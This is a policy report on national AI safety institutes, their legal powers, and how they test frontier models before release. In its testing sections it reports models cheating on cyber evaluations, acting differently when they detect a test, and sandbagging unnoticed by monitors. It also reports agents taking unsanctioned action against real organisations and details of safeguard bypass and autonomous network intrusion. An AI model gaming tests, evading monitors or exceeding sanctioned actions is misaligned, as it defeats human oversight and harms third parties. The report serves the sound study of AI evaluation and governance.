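# Can national AI safety bodies shape frontier development when firms may relocate?

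## What national AI safety bodies are and what powers they have

National AI safety bodies are government organisations that test or study the most advanced AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and an American centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. The American centre has changed its name twice since its founding, and this report calls it CAISI, the abbreviation it took in 2025. Both bodies look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, preferably before a model's public release.

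Most of these bodies can ask a company for a model but cannot demand it, and most of the companies whose models matter have their headquarters in another country. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes this problem in Britain, where AISI is not a regulator and relies on cooperation that companies may withdraw. AISI has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A government that wants stronger guarantees must consider relocation, meaning that a developer moves its legal seat, staff, computing power or new investment to another jurisdiction. It must also consider the developer's rivals, who may not be under the same pressure.

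A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so a company can stop being a frontier developer if its models fall behind. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases a model. It usually depends on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and can lawfully refuse. Testers examine the model's capabilities and its safeguards, which are the trained refusals and filters that stop it from helping with harmful requests.

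Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June. The AI Security Institute also tested both models and found their hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But testing an open-weight model after publication is too late to influence its release, since nobody can recall the copies. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, poses a different problem because outsiders may not know the model exists.

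### From Bletchley Park to a network of institutes

The first of these bodies grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, the British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies and issued its own list of nine kinds of safety practice for comparison. The list included testing by outsiders, protecting a model's parameters from theft, auditing training data, and preparing to pause development if a model crossed a risk threshold before the agreed protections were ready. The government said that it was not mandating any of these practices and that companies would be best placed to judge which applied to them.

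There was a reasonable case for that restraint. The same document acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young to produce tests that would reliably catch every risk, and a law built on such tests might have locked in the wrong ones. The government also wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms. It still needed to learn what these models could do, and had good reason to start by asking. AISI began on that voluntary basis when it took over from a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million.

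The United States announced its own institute at the summit, and the institute's first budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, often set up with British help. AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time DSIT, then its parent department, published its annual report for 2025–26.

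Legislation did not follow in Britain. Three years after the Bletchley summit, the Commons committee counted ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model and the lack of any power to halt its deployment. The argument that the science is too immature for legislation has since weakened, because the state can hold a power to obtain a model without knowing in advance which tests it will run.

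### Testing, writing standards and enforcing law

Discussion of "AI safety institutes" often conflates three jobs that require different powers: testing models, writing standards and enforcing rules. Testers need access to a model, skilled staff and computing time, and they produce findings. Standards writers need agreement among engineers and companies, and the standards they produce are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Enforcers need a statute that lets them order a company to do something and punish it for refusing.

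AISI mainly tests models and does research. CAISI also tests models, and it helps industry write voluntary standards. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces rules under the EU's AI Act.

These roles overlap in practice. AISI writes no official standards, but it offers Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the US. If enough laboratories measure their models with the same tool, it becomes a de facto standard. Government advice can also sound like an order when the government cannot issue one. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*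 (2026), which quoted him, announced no power to stop a company from releasing such a system.

Some people would separate testing from enforcement, because a company may show more to a scientist who cannot fine it. But the scientist then depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, and that dependence could affect which findings the scientist presses hardest.

### Powers, money and developers compared

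The funding figures in the table below are mostly the amounts governments first announced, so they are a poor guide to current spending. Several of the smaller bodies are networks or units inside an existing institute and share its staff. The third column covers only the body's own powers, and another part of the same state may have powers that the body lacks.

| Body | Budget and staff | Own legal power to compel access | Frontier developers in its territory |
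|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | £100m for the taskforce it replaced; over 100 technical staff | None | Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American |
| US: CAISI, within NIST | $10m at first (2024) | None; voluntary agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| EU: AI Office, within the Commission | Over 125 staff (2025) | Yes, under the AI Act | Mistral AI, in France, behind the leaders |
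| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Unit of a state IT agency | None | None at the frontier |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Unit of a state research institute | None; the science ministry enforces the country's AI law | None at the frontier; LG and Naver build large models |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | S$50m for its host, a university research centre (2022) | None | None |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | None | Cohere, behind the leaders |
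| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Network of universities and institutes, under the national AI programme | None | None at the frontier |
| France: INESIA | Network of existing state agencies, with no separate legal form | None; EU law applies | Mistral AI |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutes | None; the internet regulator requires security assessments of public AI services | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |

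The safety body with the strongest legal powers is not where most of the leading developers are. Only the EU's body, among those in the table, can itself compel a company to give access to a model, and the EU's only notable developer trails the leaders. Most frontier developers are in the United States, where the American centre works with them by agreement. In China, a regulator imposes the compulsory checks, and the safety association, which foreign institutes would deal with as their counterpart, has no part in imposing them.

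This is why it matters whether a government is a developer's home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. A home government can use ordinary domestic law to reach the firm's directors, employees and computers, and it can restrict what the firm sends abroad. Other governments can only offer expertise, set conditions on access to their markets, or ask the firm to cooperate. The Commons committee observed that firms headquartered in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach, build most of the leading models.

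That last phrase goes a little too far. It holds for a location-based rule, which binds a firm because of where it is established or does its work. But British law could instead use a market-access rule, which binds any firm that sells in a territory. Parliament could also regulate Google DeepMind's work in London, whatever the nationality of its shareholders. The committee was still right about AISI's position in November 2026, when the institute had no statutory claim on anyone's model, at home or abroad. This left it exposed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that the institute waited 17 days to regain access.

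The British government is seeking firmer powers. On 19 October 2026 it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the clause, that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refuse. The government describes a narrower purpose. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the state understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Both accounts may be fair, since a broadly worded power can be used modestly at first. The clause would reach developers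 through the essential services that depend on their models, which is much narrower than a general right to see every frontier model before release.

### What the changes of name announced

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Biden, it worked with companies on evaluation and standards, and both political parties considered it important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The second Trump administration was less supportive. The institute was absent from the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and narrowly avoided deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. The government later chose a different name from the one in Axios' headline.

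In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the body kept testing AI systems and making voluntary agreements with developers. More significantly, the US Department of Commerce also told CAISI to search the AI systems of America's adversaries for hidden backdoors and signs of foreign influence, and to represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The public body that works most closely with OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore also instructed to oppose some of the rules that other governments might write for them.

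On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that the change covered the whole executive branch. CAISI accordingly became CAISSI, its latest name. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms the name and sets out a mandate close to the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". The agreements and standards are still voluntary, and evaluations still concentrate on what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nothing in the mandate suggests that the centre gained or lost any powers.

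AISI went through a milder version of the same change. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the official reason was a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The shift was smaller than the new name suggests, since AISI still lists research on alignment and control among its tasks. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and control research tries to limit the harm a model could do if alignment failed.

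In July 2026, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, nearer the Prime Minister and a new AI taskforce. The move probably raises AISI's standing in Whitehall, but it also shows how easily ministers can move the institute, because no statute fixes its place or duties. CAISI has the same weakness. A draft bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by law. That would make it harder for a later administration to abolish or redirect the centre, even if the bill gave it no power over developers.

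### Four things that influence could mean

A national AI safety body could shape frontier development by changing a safeguard, a release date, a training decision or an industry standard, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A developer that strengthens a filter after government testers break through it has changed a safeguard, usually with little difficulty and without delaying the launch. Moving a release date is harder because customers and rivals are watching. Training decisions are more internal to the company and include what data to use, how large a model to build and whether to train it at all. They matter because, as the British government noted in 2023, a dangerous model can cause harm through theft or internal deployment without ever going on sale. Influence on these decisions is also the hardest to detect, because a decision not to train a model leaves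 little public trace. An industry standard works more slowly but spreads further, since it can change the practices of companies that the body has never tested, including companies in countries where it has no authority.

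## How a government test of a new model is carried out

AISI tested how well a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a computer network from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI had determined much of what AISI could conclude before testing began, because a developer that grants access voluntarily also chooses which version to supply, which protections to remove and how long the testers may use it.

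### Choosing a model and agreeing terms

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that the institute looks for models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. One clue is the computing power used in training, since capability tends to rise with it. AISI accepts that this rule could miss other risky systems. The developer of a closed model also decides when AISI learns that there is a model to test. By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after that open-weight model was released.

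The two sides then have to agree terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a tester needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. It also describes ways to protect the developer, such as non-disclosure agreements and temporary accounts that expire. Developers can reasonably worry that testers who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and that a leaked description of a filter would help people evade it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.

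Governments can share this work. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

The developer has the most control when it hands over the model. The levels in the table are not strict steps, and a tester may receive several at once.

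| What the tester receives | What the tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What an ordinary user can get out of the model | The model's full ability, which refusals and filters may hide |
| A version with safeguards off | Roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the protections | How hard it is to get past them |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a poor effort or a lack of ability | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
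| Details of the safeguards | Where the protections are weak, and whether the developer's claims about them hold | Weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for |
| The weights | What further training could bring out, and what some of the model's internal activity looks like | What much of that activity means |

Charnock and colleagues call access black-box when testers can only put questions to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which make measurements less noisy. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to train the model further. A company can provide it without giving the tester a copy of the model, by letting outsiders run certain analyses through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own computers.

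Testers benefit from having versions of a model with and without safeguards. SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, describes one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied several variants of the same underlying model: one with full production safeguards, one with the external biological filters off, and one with neither filters nor trained refusals. SecureBio asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological work. The production variants refused every time. An early variant with only the filters off rarely refused, so the model's trained refusals had become weak and the filters were masking the problem. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. A tester with only the public interface would have seen the model refuse every time and had no reason to suspect a problem.

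Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Most frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and testers read these for signs that a model is quietly refusing or planning something it should not. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model's reasoning is often shorter than its predecessor's and omits more of the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI also measured how well models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of similar length, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could in principle shape it for a monitor too, although OpenAI saw no sign of the model hiding complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

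### Automated tasks, expert attacks and human volunteers

The cheapest tests are automated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. A second language model typically marks the answers against an expert-written rubric, and the testers check its marking against human scores. Other automated tests give the model software tools and a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, so a machine can easily score the result. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. Automated tests can assess many capabilities quickly, but they only loosely resemble real use, and AISI advises against drawing strong claims from them alone.

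In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something harmful. They may work through the steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. They also try to break the model's safeguards and measure how much effort this takes. For certain requests, AISI found a forty-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

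Human uplift studies test whether a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do, or could not do easily. AISI had people without scientific training write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The study measured only written instructions, and someone with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Even so, the result is closer to what a government wants to know than a quiz score is.

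Uplift studies take a long time to design and run, so testers cannot do one for every danger. In 2024 AISI planned its work in tiers. A light round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If something worrying turns up, a standard round adds some expert work and takes another one to two weeks. An elevated round adds full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, and can last several weeks. The developer has no say in the questions AISI writes, but its release date largely determines how many tiers AISI can complete before launch.

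### Why a failed attempt shows less than a successful one

If a model breaks into a test network, testers know it can do so under those conditions, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped it too early. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and retry after errors, can make a large difference. AISI reports that in late 2024 the best external scaffolds raised average success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%. It has also found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes which tasks a model can solve.

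A model can also fail a test by chance. One with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten independent runs in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Expert red-teamers usually try each scenario only once, so a single failure proves very little.

Readers can easily make too much of a negative finding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in many targets but reported no successes against fully hardened ones. AISI later tested the same model on a different hardened target, and it got in on every run it completed. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, but the later test showed that the earlier result was not a ceiling on the model's ability.

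Testers also have to check successes, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may have shown little of the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did, which takes time even with software to help.

### Comparing, reporting and publishing

Testers need a baseline to interpret a model's score. AISI gave its question sets to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scores 60% in biology has done much better than the experts. Other baselines are earlier models, or people with an internet search and no AI. The developer has the least control over this part of the test, because AISI can recruit its own experts and run its tasks on models already on sale. Comparing models fairly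 is difficult, though. AISI notes that testers must decide how much effort to spend on getting the best out of each model, and unequal effort could make one look better than another.

The tester then reports to the developer, often while the model is still changing. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before release. The developer decides what to change in response and whether to move the launch date.

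The tested company also decides what goes into its own account of the model. The table of contents of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists sections on AISI's tests of alignment and of how easily monitors could follow the model's behaviour. Readers may therefore first see a government finding in a document that the tested company wrote.

AISI does not publish the details of its most dangerous tasks because they could help someone cause harm. Its Trends Report pools results to show general progress, not to compare particular models or developers. That was a sensible choice for a report about trends, but a customer cannot use it to find out whose safeguards were weakest. AISI's December report on the Astra models is more useful for this because it names the models and gives their scores.

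### The Astra models and AISI's hardest network

AISI calls its simulated computer networks "cyber ranges". In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company and has a route through it that AISI left for models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit an attack path in a network with no intentional way in.

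*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research computers have separate systems of accounts and permissions. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software looks for malicious activity on individual machines. Each model began on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the network. AISI's only guidance was the objective, which was to take administrative control of the research computers. The model would prove it had done so by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

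| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range, and nobody measured how long human attackers would have taken to get through it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects some news coverage that compared those five months with the model's five hours.

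How the models succeeded may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Fixing known weaknesses helps a company defend against known attack techniques, but it helps less against an attacker that can work out new techniques for under $200.

AISI disclosed several reasons for caution. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI described the released version as having tighter safeguards than the one AISI tested. The test network had automatic protections but no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud services.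 A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, which may have removed an obstacle.

AISI also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that this put the models in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network but no password. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

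AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives a model this rating if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out new attacks from end to end on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The evidence is strong on the novelty of the attacks and the models' independence. It is weaker on "end to end", because the router error let the models skip the break-in stage. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, and more computing power or a human helper might have taken the models further. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

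### Where testing breaks down

Time is the most obvious constraint. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In 2024, AISI estimated that even a light round of testing, with quality checks and a report, would take one to two weeks. Better software has probably shortened some of that work since, but the tasks have also grown. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, one run through Zero Energy takes nearly two days. Testers can run many copies at once, as AISI must have done in November, but this doesn't speed up an expert's careful reading of an unexpected result. When time is short, testers are also more likely to use existing tests than to design new ones for the model.

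Testers may examine a different version of a model from the one customers use. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, saved further into development, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Some of that gap could be luck, given so few attempts, but the newer version also completed an industrial range that no model had passed before. Developers can also change a model after release by connecting it to new tools or letting customers train it further. AISI argued in 2024 for repeating tests after significant changes of this kind, which requires continued access after launch.

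Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. This is worse than ordinary measurement error because repeating the test does not average it out. A model that is careful only under observation will look careful every time. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, an agent inside AISI's closed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra, under similar instructions, could underperform without its monitors noticing. OpenAI also acknowledges that not observing failures does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings.

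Realistic tests can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later tightened its security. Zero Energy had no internet connection, which made it safer but less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model. Testers will face this trade-off more often as models improve, because more capable models have a greater need for realistic testing but are also more dangerous to test that way.

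A developer's own staff may use a model for weeks or months before it reaches outside testers, and in that time it can write the company's code and run experiments. OpenAI's rules require protections for internal use of a model with Astra's hacking skills, and the company says it encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored its work and made it pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements until that work complied, which suggests that some of it had begun without all the protections. An outside test shortly before launch would have come too late to catch anything that went wrong during that work.

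Testing earlier would help, and AISI suggested in 2024 that testers might examine a model during training once it outperformed the best existing models. AISI has since begun to test the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. This work gives AISI some view of internal deployment, but a company must first grant it access.

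## Why developers give access and when they withhold it

Developers agree to a voluntary test only if they expect to gain from it or to lose by refusing. Those gains and losses vary by company and by release, which helps explain why AISI's access has been so uneven since 2023.

### What a developer gains from a test

The most immediate benefit to developers is skilled help. AISI has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). A developer that gives them access can learn about weaknesses before criminals find them, and British taxpayers pay for the work.

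Governments also know things about threats that companies do not, as Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow, points out in an August 2026 article for CEPA, a think tank. Developers benefit from this knowledge only indirectly, through the questions that secret intelligence can help testers choose. Under the arrangement TIME described in January 2025, AISI's staff did not type classified material into models running on company computers. They asked about a harmless virus instead, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments with it could do the same with a dangerous one.

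A government test also helps a company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's tests in documents they published with new models in 2024, and Google DeepMind cited AISI when British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a promise. Readers can take such a mention to mean more than the test established, because AISI can identify dangers but does not certify models as safe.

The British government buys AI services as well as testing models. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers AISI's work, and the wider deal also covers public services and computing infrastructure. When the government announced the deal, it noted that OpenAI's models already ran several tools in Humphrey, Whitehall's AI assistant. Under the memorandum, cooperating gives OpenAI no advantage in future procurement, but a company that hopes to sell to Whitehall still has a reason to stay on good terms with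 ministers.

Voluntary testing can also help companies argue against compulsory rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, contend that evaluations can steer governments towards standards that industry controls. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who responded to a proposed California safety law in 2024 by calling the youth of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge accept that evaluations may still protect the public. They describe how companies can use evaluations but don't establish why any particular company agreed to a test. Developers' positions also change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in September 2026 Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier".

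### What a test costs, and when the cost rises

Delay is the easiest cost of testing to measure. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, holding it back for two weeks would postpone $140 million in sales. Two weeks is the upper end of AISI's 2024 estimate for a light round of tests with a report. Testing also takes up engineers' time. They have to set up secure accounts, prepare versions with different safeguards and answer questions, often when they are busiest with the launch.

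Leaks are rarer but could cost far more, since a rival could obtain the model's weights, the company's most valuable property. The company may also prefer not to learn of a serious flaw days before launch, because managers would then have to either fix it late or knowingly release a flawed model, which could look worse in a later lawsuit than ignorance.

These incentives respond differently as a model becomes more valuable or its release more urgent:

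- Delay and leaks become more expensive, especially when a rival is about to launch.
- Expertise and classified knowledge become more useful, because a more capable model can do more damage.
- The reputational reason for testing before launch weakens, because the company can get much of the same credit by sharing the model afterwards, when testing no longer delays sales.
- The case against compulsory rules gives each company only a weak reason to cooperate. If legislators hold back, every developer benefits, including those that gave AISI nothing. The incentive weakens further once a government has shelved its plans to legislate.

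If this is right, AISI should find it easiest to get early access when a developer is in no hurry to release a model or is itself worried about it. Claude Mythos Preview fits that prediction. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release, so testing did not delay a public launch. According to CEPA, AISI was the only tester outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its evaluation within a week. Developers racing to release would be more likely to offer access late or not at all.

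### The promises of 2023

Developers first promised access before AISI existed. In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release. He announced the deal in June as "early or priority access". TIME reports that officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details.

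The government then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. They considered the weights their most valuable intellectual property and feared that other governments, democratic or not, would demand the same. Officials realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They also concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning such arguments.

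Testing on company computers created another problem, because staff who could watch the tests might adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed to keep classified information out of the models. The developers' concessions show that AISI had some bargaining power even without a statute.

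At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The companies named were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. But the announcement did not specify which models they would share, how long before launch, or what would happen if a test went badly.

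The disagreements became public in February 2024, when China Daily relayed a Financial Times report in which sources close to the companies stressed that AISI's tests did not legally bind them to change or delay a release. They also wanted AISI to work faster. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that AISI was putting this into practice.

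A few months later, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its best model, without giving AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

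AISI gave a more positive account that May, describing "real engagement" from leading companies. But it mentioned only one frontier model tested before deployment, which is consistent with Politico's report. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, since TIME later learned that AISI had tested it before launch. The Bletchley wording was so loose that it is hard to identify a term the other companies broke, but they plainly fell short of what Sunak had led the public to expect.

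Access improved later that year, when AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, according to TIME, including at least three frontier models before their launch. Clark's complaint may therefore have been partly fair, since the two sides needed time to work out practical arrangements. Bad publicity may also have helped improve access.

### Seoul and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

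Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing. These promises were more specific than the Bletchley ones but still voluntary.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes its safety tests. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google published a short card 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety, and that on 28 April it added a longer document that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google later told TIME that AISI was among those given the model, but only after its release.

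On 29 August a cross-party group of parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 of them as signatories. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they objected to the delay and to the company's refusal to confirm whether AISI had tested the model. They asked Google to name its outside testers in future and say when the testing took place.

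Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". In April, a Google product director had argued that the model was an "experimental" release and that a model card would follow at the full launch.

The reply was accurate about AISI's involvement but left out the timing. According to TIME and Nolan, signatories had promised to disclose outside testing, so receiving AISI's verdict late was not in itself a clear breach. Failing to say who had tested the model is harder to defend. The "experimental" label is also a weak excuse, because Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

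Other companies also fell short. At the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and Nolan found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A foreign company with few British staff could have ignored such a letter more easily.

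### What the later agreements oblige developers to do

AISI has written arrangements with several developers. CEPA lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to get models before deployment.

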